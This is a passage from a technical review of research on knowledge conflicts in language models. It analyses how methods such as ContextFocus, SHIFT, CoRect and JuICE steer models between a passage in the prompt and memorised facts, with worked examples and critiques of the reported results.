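| "Ignore the context" | Instruction favours memory, relevance favours context | Instruction favours memory, and so does relevance |

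If both vectors measured the same thing, they would rank the four kinds of prompts in the same order; otherwise, their rankings would differ on the two mixed cases. Neither paper reports this comparison.

### Does context shrink the memory signal or rotate the activation?

Both methods can change the answer by moving the activation along a single direction, but they do not show how a false passage affects an unedited activation. *Simulated Adoption* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) compares two possibilities. The passage might lengthen the activation, so that the memorised answer makes up a smaller share of it, or turn the activation towards the false answer without lengthening it.

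The difference matters because of a normalisation step that the models apply just before the output matrix. Leaving out constants, this step divides the activation by its length, so the score of a token y is

score(y) = (h · w_y) / ‖h‖

where w_y is the token's row in the output matrix. Multiplying the whole activation by 0.5 therefore leaves every score unchanged.

Suppose that the activation has two dimensions, with w = (1, 0) for "Paris" and w = (0, 1) for "Lyon":

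| | Activation | Length | Score of "Paris" | Score of "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole activation halved | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| "Lyon" added, "Paris" unchanged | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Turned without growing | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the third row, the amount of "Paris" is still 3, but its score falls because the activation is longer. Zhang and Lin call this dilution. In the fourth row, the activation's length stays the same, but the passage has removed some of the "Paris" component. Both changes turn the activation by the same angle, about 53 degrees, and produce the same scores. Dilution is therefore a form of rotation, and the two cases differ in whether the activation also grows.

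To find out, they took 300 questions from MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, and added various statements that presented a wrong answer as correct, for 1,500 runs in total. They kept the cases where a model answered correctly without the statement and switched to the wrong answer with it. In these cases, they compared the activations at the last token, h without the statement and h′ with it.

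Dilution predicts that the ratio ‖h‖/‖h′‖ will be well below 1. For rotation, they measured the cosine between the change h′ − h and the correct token's vector w. A cosine of −1 would mean that the statement pushes directly against the correct answer, and a cosine of 0 that it pushes at a right angle to it. In the third row of the example, the ratio is 0.6 and the cosine is 0. In the fourth row, they are 1 and about −0.45. The averages for the three models were:

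| Model | Length ratio ‖h‖/‖h′‖ | Cosine with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.978 | −0.060 |
| Qwen-3-4B | about 1.01 | −0.115 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.06 | −0.146 |

These ratios largely rule out dilution as the main cause. The activation's length grew only in Llama-3.1-8B, by about 2%, which on its own would lower the correct token's score by about 2%. But the scores often fell from clearly positive to around zero or below. The small changes in length are also consistent with Zhao and colleagues, who found no significant difference in hidden-state length between contextual and memorised answers.

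Zhang and Lin also conclude from the cosines that the false statement bypasses the memorised answer without suppressing it. The evidence for this is weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional space, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so almost any added text could produce a value near zero. The measured cosines are small, but they are all negative and larger in magnitude than 0.016, which suggests some suppression.

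The scores below zero also point to suppression. In the third row of the example, adding "Lyon" at a right angle to "Paris" reduces the score of "Paris" but can never make it negative. A negative score requires a change with a component in the direction opposite to "Paris".

Differences in the cosine explained 90% of the variation in the score drop in Qwen and 87% in GLM, which Zhang and Lin treat as support for their account. However, when the length of the activation barely changes, the drop is roughly the size of the change in the activation multiplied by the negative of this cosine and a constant, so a strong correlation nearly follows from the definitions. The correlation also suggests that the drop depends on the part of the change that opposes the correct answer, rather than the part at a right angle to it.

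The study does not compare conflicting statements with ones that support the correct answer or are unrelated to the question. If those also produced cosines near zero, the right angle would not be specific to conflict. If the models answered the multiple-choice questions with a letter, w was the vector for a letter such as "B" rather than for the remembered fact.

Zhang and Lin also did not edit the activations, so they could not test whether the memorised answer was still available. The results from Minder and colleagues offer some evidence that it is, since changing one value at layer 16 brought back the memorised answer for most questions. But this change came before layer 24 had loaded either answer. The model could still retrieve "Paris", but this does not mean that "Paris" remains intact in the last layer's activation after the model has chosen "Lyon".

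Magnitude may matter more when a document enters through the model's weights instead of the prompt. In *The Override Gap*, Cheng, Shi and Li (2026) found that a network converting documents into weight changes produced changes of about equal strength for every document, so facts that were frequent in training tended to prevail over the document.

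## ContextFocus and SHIFT: steering in retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and puts them in the prompt. The model can then answer with facts that are newer or more specialised than its training data.

ContextFocus steers the model towards the retrieved passages by making the same edit on every prompt. SHIFT instead uses a gate, a small unit that adjusts how strongly to change the computation based on the activation.

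### The ContextFocus direction

*ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model's memory is out of date. The prompt states that Brian Niccol is the CEO of Starbucks and asks who the CEO is. Llama-3.1-8B rejects the passage and names Kevin Johnson, but answers "Brian Niccol" when steered.

To find the steering direction, they ran each model on 1,501 NQSwap questions in two versions. One contained an instruction to answer from the context, an altered passage and the question, while the other contained only the question. The direction is the average difference between the activations at the last token:

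v = mean[h(instruction, passage, question) − h(question)]

They drew each instruction at random from 20 wordings, so that v would depend less on any one of them.

This contrast adds both an instruction and a passage. To separate their effects, Anand and colleagues also built one vector from the passage alone and another from the instruction alone. Llama-3.1-8B gave the contextual answer to 55.5% of NQSwap questions without steering, 67.0% with the passage vector, 64.0% with the instruction vector and 75.4% with the combined vector. The combined vector is the sum of the other two, and its gain of 19.9 points is almost exactly the sum of their gains (11.5 and 8.5). Combining them therefore seems to add nothing beyond their separate effects, although Anand and colleagues conclude that contrasting both together is critical.

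### Choosing the layer and the strength

Anand and colleagues steered one layer at a time on 200 other NQSwap questions and kept the layer that produced contextual answers most often. This was layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B, 11 in Mistral-7B and 32 in Llama-3.1-70B. Layer 13 is also among the layers that SpARE edits in Llama3-8B.

ContextFocus adds αv while the model generates its answer. The paper's formula starts the edit after the last prompt token, which would leave the first answer token unchanged. In the Starbucks example, however, steering changes the first word from "Kevin" to "Brian", so the code probably edits the last prompt token too.

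The researchers used α = 2 in all main experiments, because stronger steering made the model repeat itself. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 questions and counted an output as repetitive if its score for immediately repeated words or short phrases exceeded 5%:

| Steering strength α | Contextual answers (%) | Repetitive outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 60.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 0.2 |
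| 3 | 57.3 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 24.3 | 52.9 |

This measure detects only repetition, so it misses wrong answers such as "Brian Nic", which the Starbucks answer became at α = 3. The paper also does not test steering on prompts where passage and memory agree, or on unrelated tasks such as maths, where Zhang and colleagues found that SAE steering somewhat reduced performance.

In another example, the passage describes the first Harry Potter book, but the question is about a prophecy in the fifth. The unsteered model answers from memory, while the steered one replies that the passage contains no prophecy. Anand and colleagues count this as an improvement because the model stays within its sources, but a user whose search returned the wrong passage might prefer an answer from memory.

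Steering adds little running time. The average answer from Mistral-7B took 1.18 seconds with ContextFocus and 1.16 without. For Llama-3.1-8B, the time fell from 1.91 to 1.25 seconds, but only because the steered answers were half as long. COIECD, a contrastive decoding method that needs three passes through the model, took 4 to 5 seconds. Computing the steering direction took 13 minutes on an A100.

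### ContextFocus on ConFiQA

The main tests used ConFiQA, a benchmark that pairs questions with false passages. It has three parts: single-step questions, multi-step questions with one false fact, and multi-step questions with several false facts. Because the direction came from NQSwap, these tests measure transfer to a new dataset.

Anand and colleagues compared ContextFocus with COIECD, with ContextDPO (which fine-tunes the model to prefer answers from the context) and with the O&I ("opinion and instruction") prompt. This prompt presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". Each cell gives the percentage of contextual answers on the three parts of ConFiQA, in the order above.

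| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35 / 30 / 12 | 59 / 29 / 20 | 47 / 37 / 29 |
| COIECD | 35 / 34 / 15 | 62 / 33 / 26 | not tested |
| ContextDPO | 58 / 58 / 46 | 73 / 42 / 33 | not tested |
| O&I prompt | 70 / 37 / 30 | 66 / 42 / 37 | 64 / 52 / 51 |
| ContextFocus | 71 / 54 / 53 | 68 / 40 / 35 | 66 / 47 / 41 |
| ContextFocus with O&I | 78 / 49 / 49 | 75 / 51 / 51 | 75 / 54 / 53 |
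| ContextDPO with O&I | 81 / 60 / 59 | 77 / 57 / 57 | not tested |

ContextFocus improves on the unsteered model in every test, but its advantage over a good prompt is less clear. On single-step questions, the O&I prompt alone comes within 2 points of ContextFocus in all three models. On multi-step questions, the prompt does slightly better than ContextFocus in Mistral-7B and 5 to 10 points better in Llama-3.1-70B, and only Llama-3.1-8B gains much more from steering than from the prompt.

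Anand and colleagues describe steering and prompting as complementary, which holds for Mistral-7B and the 70B model. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, adding the O&I prompt to ContextFocus lowered the multi-step scores by about 5 points. With the prompt, ContextDPO scored highest on every part in both models where they tested it, though it changes the model's weights and took 5.6 hours to train.

The researchers also computed directions from ConFiQA's own training questions. Increasing the number of examples from 1,500 to 13,500 hardly changed the direction (cosine similarity 0.9999). Surprisingly, these directions did worse on ConFiQA than the NQSwap direction, producing 55%, 44% and 26% contextual answers in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 71%, 54% and 53%. The researchers do not explain why. A later paper, *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), looks for a steering direction that generalises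 across knowledge conflicts.

Anand and colleagues list the fixed steering strength α as a limitation. A larger α would help with some prompts but spoil the answers to others, so they suggest adjusting it for each input.

### What the SHIFT gate reads and changes

*SHIFT* (2026) adds a small trainable gate to an otherwise frozen model. A revised version of the paper renames the method SPARK, and there Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, place one gate in each layer. The gate reads the residual stream h just before the MLP and computes a number g between 0 and 2, which then scales the MLP's output. Leaving out normalisation:

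g = 2σ(w·h + b)

h′ = h + g × MLP(h)

If w·h + b is 0, then g = 1 and the layer works as usual. A value of −1 gives g ≈ 0.54, so the MLP contributes about half as much, and a value of 1 gives g ≈ 1.46. The gate has the same form as a linear probe, with its output doubled. Training starts with w and b at zero, so the model initially behaves as if it had no gates. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 gates have about 131,000 parameters in total, or 0.0016% of the model.

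SHIFT scales the MLPs because earlier research found that they store facts, so scaling them down should weaken memory and scaling them up should strengthen it. This is only roughly true at the final prompt position, because in experiments by Minder and colleagues the memorised answer reached that position mainly through attention. MLPs also have other functions, so changing g affects more than the recall of facts.

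### How SHIFT learns when to trust memory

Nobody knows the right gate values in advance, so Li and colleagues trained the gates on the answers they produced. They first asked the model each question five times without a passage. If at least three answers agreed, they took that answer as the model's memory and built one of two kinds of training example:

- If the memorised answer was wrong, they added a passage supporting the correct answer, which the model should follow.
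- If the memorised answer was right, they added a passage on a similar topic that did not contain it. The model should then keep its own answer.

Each kind made up about half of the training data. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers. An answer earned up to one point for using the required format and another for being correct. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, then adjusted the gates to make the better answers of the four more probable. Two penalties kept the gates small and the model's output close to its original behaviour.

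SHIFT is scored on whether the model gives the correct answer, whichever source contains it, while ContextFocus always steers the model towards the passage.

### Does the gate beat constant steering?

As a control, Li and colleagues trained gates that ignore h, so each layer scales its MLP by the same amount on every prompt. The table gives average F1 scores on the question-answering datasets HotpotQA, SearchQA and TriviaQA.

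| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 59.9 | 78.3 |
| Constant gates | 60.2 | 78.3 |
| Gates that read h, trained for format only | 65.2 | 78.4 |
| Gates that read h, full training | 69.1 | 79.2 |

Constant gates barely helped either model. Gates that took h as input added about 9 points in the smaller model but less than 1 in the larger one. More than half of the smaller model's gain also appeared when training rewarded only the format, so the model may have gained much of it by putting answers in a form the scoring could recognise.

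SHIFT's effect on Qwen3-8B is clearer when the results are split by which source was right than in the overall average. Li and colleagues scored each group of questions on six datasets. When memory was right and the passage was wrong, SHIFT raised the average F1 from 40.5 to 52.0. When the passage was right and memory was wrong, F1 stayed at 66.1. When both were right, it rose slightly, from 84.8 to 85.5. In this larger model, SHIFT mainly helps preserve correct answers from memory when the passage is wrong, without making the model less likely to use a correct passage. ContextFocus would be expected to make the model less likely to keep those answers from memory.

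Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 60.2% to 59.0% in the smaller model and from 74.8% to 74.7% in the larger one.

These results show that reading h works better than applying a fixed scale to each MLP. ContextFocus is not among the baselines, so they don't establish whether SHIFT beats it. A fixed scale is also a weaker kind of constant steering than ContextFocus, because it can only strengthen or weaken what the MLPs already produce, while ContextFocus adds a direction chosen for its link to the passage and the instruction. A direct comparison would run SHIFT and ContextFocus on the same conflicts and measure accuracy separately for right and wrong passages.

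### Relevance or truth?

Many of the "wrong" passages in SHIFT's training data are off-topic or incomplete and don't state a false answer. In one example, the question asks which Old Trafford club Joe Ford played for, but the passage is about Peter Ford, another footballer. SHIFT answers "Manchester United" from memory. A gate can get this right just by detecting that the passage doesn't answer the question. The Lyon prompt is harder because its passage gives a false answer.

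SHIFT's results on ConFiQA suggest that much of what it learned is relevance. ConFiQA counts an answer as correct if it matches the false passage, so a gate that detected false statements should lower the score on questions the model can answer correctly without the passage. Instead, SHIFT raised Qwen3-8B's scores from 27.2% to 28.6% on single-step questions, from 21.3% to 30.3% on multi-step questions with one false fact, and from 18.5% to 21.1% on multi-step questions with several. Better formatting may explain some of the increase, because ConFiQA scores answers by exact match.

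The gate values also separate the two kinds of conflict only moderately well. Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Qwen3-8B's gate values to predict which source was right, and it reached an AUROC of 0.707.

### CoRect: locating the layers that suppress the context

*CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) also adapts its edit to each prompt, but does so by choosing which layers to edit. Ma, Zhang and Nie applied the logit lens to every layer on 500 conflicts from Natural Questions. In 282 of them, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the model's final answer. They attribute this loss to later MLPs that overwrite the passage's answer with a memorised one, though they accept that some changes in rank may be part of ordinary reasoning.

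At each step, CoRect runs the model with the full prompt and again with only the instruction. It then picks a target token that the full prompt makes much more probable and that the model attends to in the passage. With w as the target token's row in the output matrix and m as a layer's MLP output, the layer counts as suppressing the target if m·w is negative. CoRect removes that part of the output:

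m′ = m − (m·w / ‖w‖²)w

For example, if w = (1, 0) and m = (−2, 3), the edited output is (0, 3). The test for suppression is loose, since about half of all random vectors would have a negative dot product with w, but a layer whose product is only slightly negative is edited only slightly.

On NQSwap, CoRect raised the share of contextual answers in Llama3-8B from 60.7% to 79.3%, about the same as the contrastive decoding method CAD (80.1%). On the unaltered Natural Questions, CoRect scored 71.2% and CAD 68.2%. However, when Li and colleagues ran CoRect on Qwen3-8B, its average F1 was 61.0, well below the 75.1 the model reached with retrieved passages and no intervention. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that CoRect's extra passes also make it slower than ordinary generation.

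CoRect doesn't need the correct answer to find its target, but it always takes the target from the context. In the Lyon prompt, the target would be "Lyon", and CoRect would remove whatever the MLPs contribute against it.

### When following the passage gives fewer correct answers

The value of steering towards context depends on how often the passages are right. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model faces 100 conflicts between a passage and its memory, and exactly one of the two is right each time. Steering raises the share of answers that follow the passage from 60% to 90%, and the rest come from memory. Suppose also that the model is just as likely to follow a wrong passage as a right one.

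| | 80 passages are right | 40 passages are right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without steering | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 | 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 |
| Correct with steering | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 | 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42 |

The same steering adds 18 correct answers in one collection and removes 6 in the other. ConFiQA and NQSwap would record an increase from 60% to 90% in both cases, because they score agreement with the passage. If r is the share of conflicts in which the passage is right, and steering raises the share of answers that follow the passage by d, the share of correct answers changes by

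d(2r − 1)

Constant steering towards context therefore helps only if the passage is right in more than half of the conflicts.

A gate could do better, but only if it is fairly accurate. With 80 right passages and 20 wrong ones, always following the passage gives 80 correct answers. Suppose a gate switches to memory on a share x of the right passages and a share y of the wrong ones. It then gives 80(1 − x) + 20y correct answers, which exceeds 80 only if y is more than four times x. For example, a gate that rejects 10% of the right passages must reject over 40% of the wrong ones to do better than always following the passage.

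### What a gate would need to know

Even a perfect conflict probe would flag both the true report of Spain's win and the false sentence about Lyon, so detecting a conflict is not enough to determine which side is true. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* found a linear separation between conflicting and agreeing statements, but this separation has the same limit.

A gate would need to estimate how reliable both the passage and the model's memory are for the question at hand. Even in a good document collection, a passage that contradicts the model is probably wrong if the model almost always knows that type of fact. Suppose that 95% of passages are right and that errors in passages and memory are independent. If the model remembers 70% of a certain type of fact correctly, only the passage is right in 0.95 × 0.3 = 28.5% of prompts, and only memory is right in 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5%. The passage is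 then right in 89% of these conflicts. If the model remembers 99% of such facts correctly, the two shares are 0.95% and 4.95%, and the passage is right in only 16% of conflicts.

The model's confidence may indicate how reliable its memory is. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) introduces CK-PLUG, a decoding method with a single setting that moved the share of memorised answers in Llama3-8B between 9.9% and 71.9%. It also has an automatic mode that compares the model's confidence in its memory with its confidence in the passage. But in the Starbucks example, the model contradicted the passage outright, and its answer was out of date. A gate would also need the passage's date and an estimate of how likely the fact is to have changed since training, which is possible for a company's CEO but not for a dead composer's birthplace.

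*SCoNE* (2026) identifies individual neurons whose average activation at the last prompt position changes when distracting documents replace supporting ones. These neurons could help a gate ignore irrelevant passages, which SHIFT also seems to do well, but they might not respond to a relevant passage with a false answer.

Some of the missing information may not be in h. If the prompt contains only the passage's text, the activations cannot contain information about who published it or when, unless the text gives clues. The retrieval program often has this information and could add it to the prompt or pass it directly to the gate. To test whether a gate uses it, one could train the gate on conflicts where some relevant passages state false answers and others state true updates, then test it on a new collection with a different share of correct passages. A gate that had only learned to prefer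 one source would lose accuracy as that share changed.

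## Longer false passages, deprecated code and disagreeing documents

Most experiments so far use a short factual question and a passage that is false about one fact. In practice, a false article may argue for its claim at length, a programmer may tell the model that a function no longer exists, and a search may return two documents that contradict each other. Probes and edits developed on those simpler examples may not work in these cases.

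### The same falsehood in a sentence and in a paragraph

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, presented the same false facts in a weaker and a stronger form. Their ParaConflict dataset covers six kinds of facts, such as capital cities and company founders, with about 200 to 500 facts of each kind. Each fact appears at three levels:

- Without a conflict, the prompt is only the start of a sentence, such as "LeBron James plays the sport of".
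- In a sentence-level conflict, a statement that LeBron James plays tennis comes before the same opening words.
- In a paragraph-level conflict, several sentences praise his tennis career, followed by a question and the start of the answer.

Llama3-8B gave the correct answer 78.7% of the time without a conflict, 11.0% after a false sentence and 0.4% after a false paragraph.

Besides being more coherent than the sentences, the paragraphs are longer and change the format of the question, and the one about LeBron James mentions tennis four times. Fouilhé and colleagues tested length separately by inserting text about plant cells between a false sentence and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of this text raised the share of contextual answers from 29% to 93%, but in some Qwen3 and Ministral models the same amount lowered it by up to 28 and 39 percentage points, respectively. The ParaConflict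 paragraphs made the contextual answer more probable in these models too, so length alone cannot explain their effect, though repetition of the false answer still could.

Fouilhé and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained further, for example to follow instructions. Averaged over the six kinds of facts, this training made memorised answers 13 points less common in Qwen3 and 21 points more common in Ministral Instruct. Li and colleagues tested only base models, so their figures may not hold for the chat versions that most people use.

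### Heads that change sides

Earlier work had divided attention heads into memory heads and context heads. Li and colleagues tested this division by removing heads (setting their outputs to zero) in Gemma-2b on questions about capitals. Removing head 3 in layer 9 raised the probability of the contextual answer by 0.13 after a false sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after a false paragraph. The probability of the memorised answer moved in the opposite direction each time. The head therefore supported the memorised answer after a false sentence and the contextual answer after a false paragraph.

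Li and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much removing each one shifted the model toward the contextual answer in sentence-level conflicts. For two of the top four, removal had the opposite effect in paragraph-level conflicts. They conclude that the same head can support either the context or the model's stored knowledge, depending on its input.

They also removed whole layers, but this evidence is weaker. Removing almost any layer made the correct answer less probable without a conflict and more probable after a false paragraph. The test used only facts that the model knew, so the correct answer's probability started high without a conflict, but it was only about 0.03 after a false paragraph. Almost any damage to the model could move both values towards the middle. This could also explain the two heads whose effects reversed, although removing the other two heads raised the probability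 of the contextual answer at both levels.

Removing more heads did not always help more. After a false paragraph, removing the one head whose removal helped most raised the correct answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which may then change their role.

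### JuICE: running the model twice

JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", tries to avoid both problems. It chooses heads that work at every level of conflict, and it takes the edit from an undisturbed run of the model:

1. On four examples, scale each head's output up and down at all three levels and record how the probability of the desired answer changes.
2. Discard any head that makes the desired answer less probable at any level.
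3. Keep the best 5 heads to strengthen and the best 5 to weaken (10 of each in larger models).
4. Run the model on a new prompt without editing it, and save the outputs of these heads.
5. Run it again on the same prompt, adding a multiple of each saved output to the head's new output.

With a as a head's output in the second run and s as its saved output, the edit is

a′ = a + βs

where β is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. Each head's output is part of what attention adds to the residual stream, so JuICE edits the residual stream with a vector that depends on the prompt.

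In a made-up example, head A helps a later head, B, find "Lyon" in the passage, but B can also retrieve "Paris". Each number is the amount B's output adds to an answer's score.

| | "Lyon" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited run | 7 | 3 |
| A removed, B unedited | 0 | 10 |
| A and B both removed | 0 | 0 |
| JuICE with β = −1 for both | −7 | 7 |

Head B favours context in the unedited run, so a method that runs the model once would remove both A and B. But without A, B retrieves the memorised answer, so removing B also removes that answer. JuICE subtracts B's saved output (7, 3) from B's new output (0, 10), which leaves "Paris" well ahead.

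Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a transformer with two layers of one head each. It learns to recall facts and to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. In a simplified version, they show that training can produce a second-layer head that does both. When the tasks conflict, the model gives the remembered fact if

exp(C₂)C₄ > exp(C₁)C₃

Here C₁ and C₂ control how strongly the head attends to the word to copy and to the fact's subject, and C₃ and C₄ control how strongly it promotes the corresponding answers. The proof shows that one head can both copy a word and recall a fact, but not how often this happens in large models.

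### What JuICE recovers and what transfers

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six kinds of facts. Each cell gives three scores: without a conflict, after a false sentence and after a false paragraph. PH3 is the head-removal method by Jin and colleagues, with 200 examples used to choose the heads. The single-run version of JuICE scales the same heads directly.

| Method | Gemma-2b | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
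|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78 / 11 / 0 | 83 / 26 / 0 | 79 / 11 / 0 |
| Prompt to use memory | 78 / 30 / 11 | 83 / 55 / 20 | 79 / 70 / 4 |
| PH3 | 61 / 41 / 42 | 81 / 82 / 55 | 81 / 78 / 39 |
| JuICE, single run | 77 / 59 / 53 | 80 / 74 / 71 | 80 / 77 / 74 |
| JuICE | 79 / 75 / 73 | 82 / 83 / 83 | 85 / 84 / 85 |

JuICE restored the models to about their accuracy without a false passage. Its advantage over PH3 was largest on paragraphs. After a single false sentence, PH3 came within 1 point of JuICE in Llama2-7B and did slightly better than JuICE in OLMo-7B.

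These scores are far above the 47.5% of memorised answers that SpARE achieved with Llama3-8B on NQSwap, but the questions differ. ParaConflict's questions cover facts that the models mostly know, and the models' scores on its prompts without a conflict show roughly how much they can recall. Those scores aren't a strict upper limit, because JuICE also raised Llama3-8B's score on these prompts, mostly by improving its answers about book authors (from 56% to 87%).

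Li and colleagues chose heads separately for each model, using facts about capitals, and successfully reused them for the other five kinds of facts. In Gemma-2b, these heads raised accuracy on company headquarters after a false paragraph from 0% to 59%, close to the 64% without a conflict. But the four examples used to select the heads included false paragraphs, so the result does not show whether an edit fitted only on single sentences would also work on paragraphs. The researchers also tuned β on validation data, so the method needs more than four labelled examples.

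The same edits worked less well on reworded prompts. Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from about 84% to 71% at both levels of conflict, though it was below 2% without an edit.

To steer towards context, Li and colleagues chose heads using tasks such as following an instruction to end the proverb "Better late than" with "early". On NQSwap, JuICE with these heads raised Llama3-8B's rate of contextual answers from 18.5% to 35.3%, about the same as the contrastive decoding method CAD (34.7%). CAD scored 11 to 24 points higher than JuICE in three of the six models. JuICE has the highest average in every model, but that average includes the proverb task used to choose the heads, where Llama3-8B's score rose from 24.5% to 75.4%.

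### Conflicts about code

*That's Deprecated!* extends the question to programming, where an answer is a whole solution. The researchers gave Python problems to three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and treated each model's first solution as its memory. They then picked a function or operator from that solution and contradicted the model's knowledge of it in the next prompt. If the solution calls `sorted`, for example, the prompt might state that Python has removed `sorted` or replaced it with an identical function called `new_sorted`.

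When a function has been removed, the new solution counts as contextual if it avoids that function and parametric if it still uses that function. When a function has been replaced, a contextual solution must use the new function and not the old one.

This method needs no separate closed-book test, because the first solution shows what the model produces without the false statement. But most problems have several solutions, so even an unrelated sentence in the prompt might have led the model to write one without `sorted`, which the scoring would count as following the context.

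The largest model still used the removed function 83% of the time, and the smallest 95%. Size had the opposite effect on questions about capitals, where the smallest model gave the contextual answer after 48% of the plain false statements and the largest after less than 1%. Perhaps avoiding a familiar function is harder than repeating a city's name, because the model has to find another way to solve the problem.

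Naming a replacement for the supposedly removed function raised the share of contextual solutions from 17% to 26% in the largest model but lowered it in the two smaller ones. The researchers tested these solutions with the removed function disabled and the new one working. In all three models, a smaller share passed when a replacement was named. In the largest model, the pass rate fell from 81% to 55%.

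### Do probes for questions work on code?

The researchers trained a logistic regression at each layer on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, and another on the code prompts. These were probably conflict probes, although the paper describes them as source-choice probes. The paper's data consist of true and conflicting statements, and 67% of the statements for the two sets of questions are conflicting. The probes' accuracy at the first layer is also 66 to 67%, the same as a probe would get by always predicting "conflict".

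The table gives each probe's accuracy (%) and, for the transfer test, the highest accuracy at any layer.

| Model | Questions, last layer | Code, last layer | Trained on questions, tested on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 98 | 100 | 61 (layer 3) |
| 3B | 99 | 100 | 60 (layer 2) |
| 8B | 99 | 100 | 81 (layer 20) |

The code probes reached 100% accuracy by layer 6 in the smallest model and layer 12 in the largest. They may do so this early because they detect the wording of the conflict statements, such as "deprecated and removed". If the prompts without a conflict contain no similar sentence, a probe can tell the two kinds of prompt apart without detecting disagreement with the model's first solution.

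The transfer test is harder to pass by recognising one particular wording. The 81% for the largest model is the paper's headline figure for detection, and the researchers take it as a sign that larger models have a more general representation of conflict. However, 81% is the accuracy at the best of 32 layers, and that layer was chosen using the test results. Accuracy was 63% one layer earlier and 50% two layers later.

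At many layers, the accuracy was exactly 50% in every repetition. A probe that gives every prompt the same label would get this accuracy, because half of the code prompts contain a conflict. Its scores might still rank conflict prompts above the others, with a cut-off that is wrong for code, and AUROC would show whether they do. In the 3B model, accuracy fell to 28% at layer 23, so the probe's scores differed between the two groups, but the labels were the wrong way round.

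### Steering by task and direction

To build a steering vector, the researchers took the average difference between activations with and without a conflict and kept only the part along the probe's direction. They applied this vector at the layer where the probe was most accurate. According to the paper's formulas, adding it steers the model towards memory. This is surprising because the vector points towards prompts with a conflict, and in SpARE's experiments, steering towards context strengthened the conflict signal.

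A steering attempt succeeds if it changes an answer that did not already come from the desired source. Each cell lists the success rate (%) for memory first, then for context.

| Task | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 6 / 2 | 21 / 24 | 20 / 1 |
| Olympic winners | 0 / – | 1 / 20 | 4 / 24 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 31 / 16 | 32 / 17 | 26 / 11 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 0 / 24 | 41 / 6 | 20 / 6 |
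| Fitted on questions, used on code | 4 / 2 | 10 / 1 | 25 / 9 |

The last row is a test of transfer between tasks within one model. For the other rows, the researchers fitted a separate probe and vector for each model and dataset.

The researchers suggest that the model's memory is strong for capitals and Python, which appear often in training text, so steering towards memory works better there. Olympic results are rarer, so they suggest the model is easier to steer towards context on those questions. This explanation fits much of the table, but not the 3B model on capitals or the 1B model on MBPP+.

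Small samples may explain some of the unevenness. Each test used about 100 prompts, and the rates cover only those that steering could change. The largest model almost always answered questions about capitals from memory, so few prompts were left to steer toward memory. Its 20% success rate on those probably comes from one success in a total of five prompts.

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 12.6% over a random baseline. In the results, 12.6% is the largest model's overall success rate when the vector comes from questions and the task is code. The table has no column for a random vector, so it is unclear from the table how much of this rate comes from the chosen direction. A control is particularly important for code, because any edit that disrupts the model could make it leave out a function by accident, and the solution would still count as contextual.

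### Which of two documents the model uses

*Hidden Commitment* studies conflicts between paired documents from FaithEval. In one pair, the first document dates Ireland's independence to 1922 and the second to 1985. Qwen3.5-0.8B answered from the second document without mentioning the first.

The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for document choice, pointing from answers based on the first document to answers based on the second. They fitted it on 235 responses and tested it on other questions. At layer 13, it separated the two kinds of answers with an AUROC of 0.994.

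FaithEval normally puts the original answer first, so the direction could have been tracking whether the answer was true. But it worked equally well (0.997) with the documents swapped, so it tracks whether the answer comes from the first or second document, regardless of which one is correct.

The researchers read the activations at the tokens where the response states its answer. The signal was much weaker at the final prompt position, so the direction is of little use as an early warning. Once the model has written "1985", a program can identify which document the answer came from by comparing it with both, which is how the researchers labelled their data.

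They also tested whether the direction influences the answer, using the edit

h′ = h + δ × RMS(h) × v

where v has length 1. RMS(h) is the length of h divided by the square root of its number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, δ = 3 adds a vector about a tenth as long as h. They applied this edit near the end of the prompt and around the start of the answer.

Without steering, 51.5% of 200 answers came from the second document. With δ = 3 the share rose to 74.7%, and with δ = −3 it fell to 32.2%. With random directions, the share stayed between 51.0% and 52.3%. Steering changed 76 answers as intended and two the opposite way. Unlike the code experiment, this one clearly shows that the effect is specific to the chosen direction.

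The researchers call their experiment with Gemma 3 1B a transfer check, but they fitted a new direction at layer 12, so it is a replication in the sense used for the earlier probes. The new direction reached an AUROC of 0.98, but steering with it changed only 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction. One reason may be the steering strength, which was δ = 0.05 in Gemma and up to 3 in Qwen. If both values use the same scale, the edit in Gemma was up to 60 times weaker.

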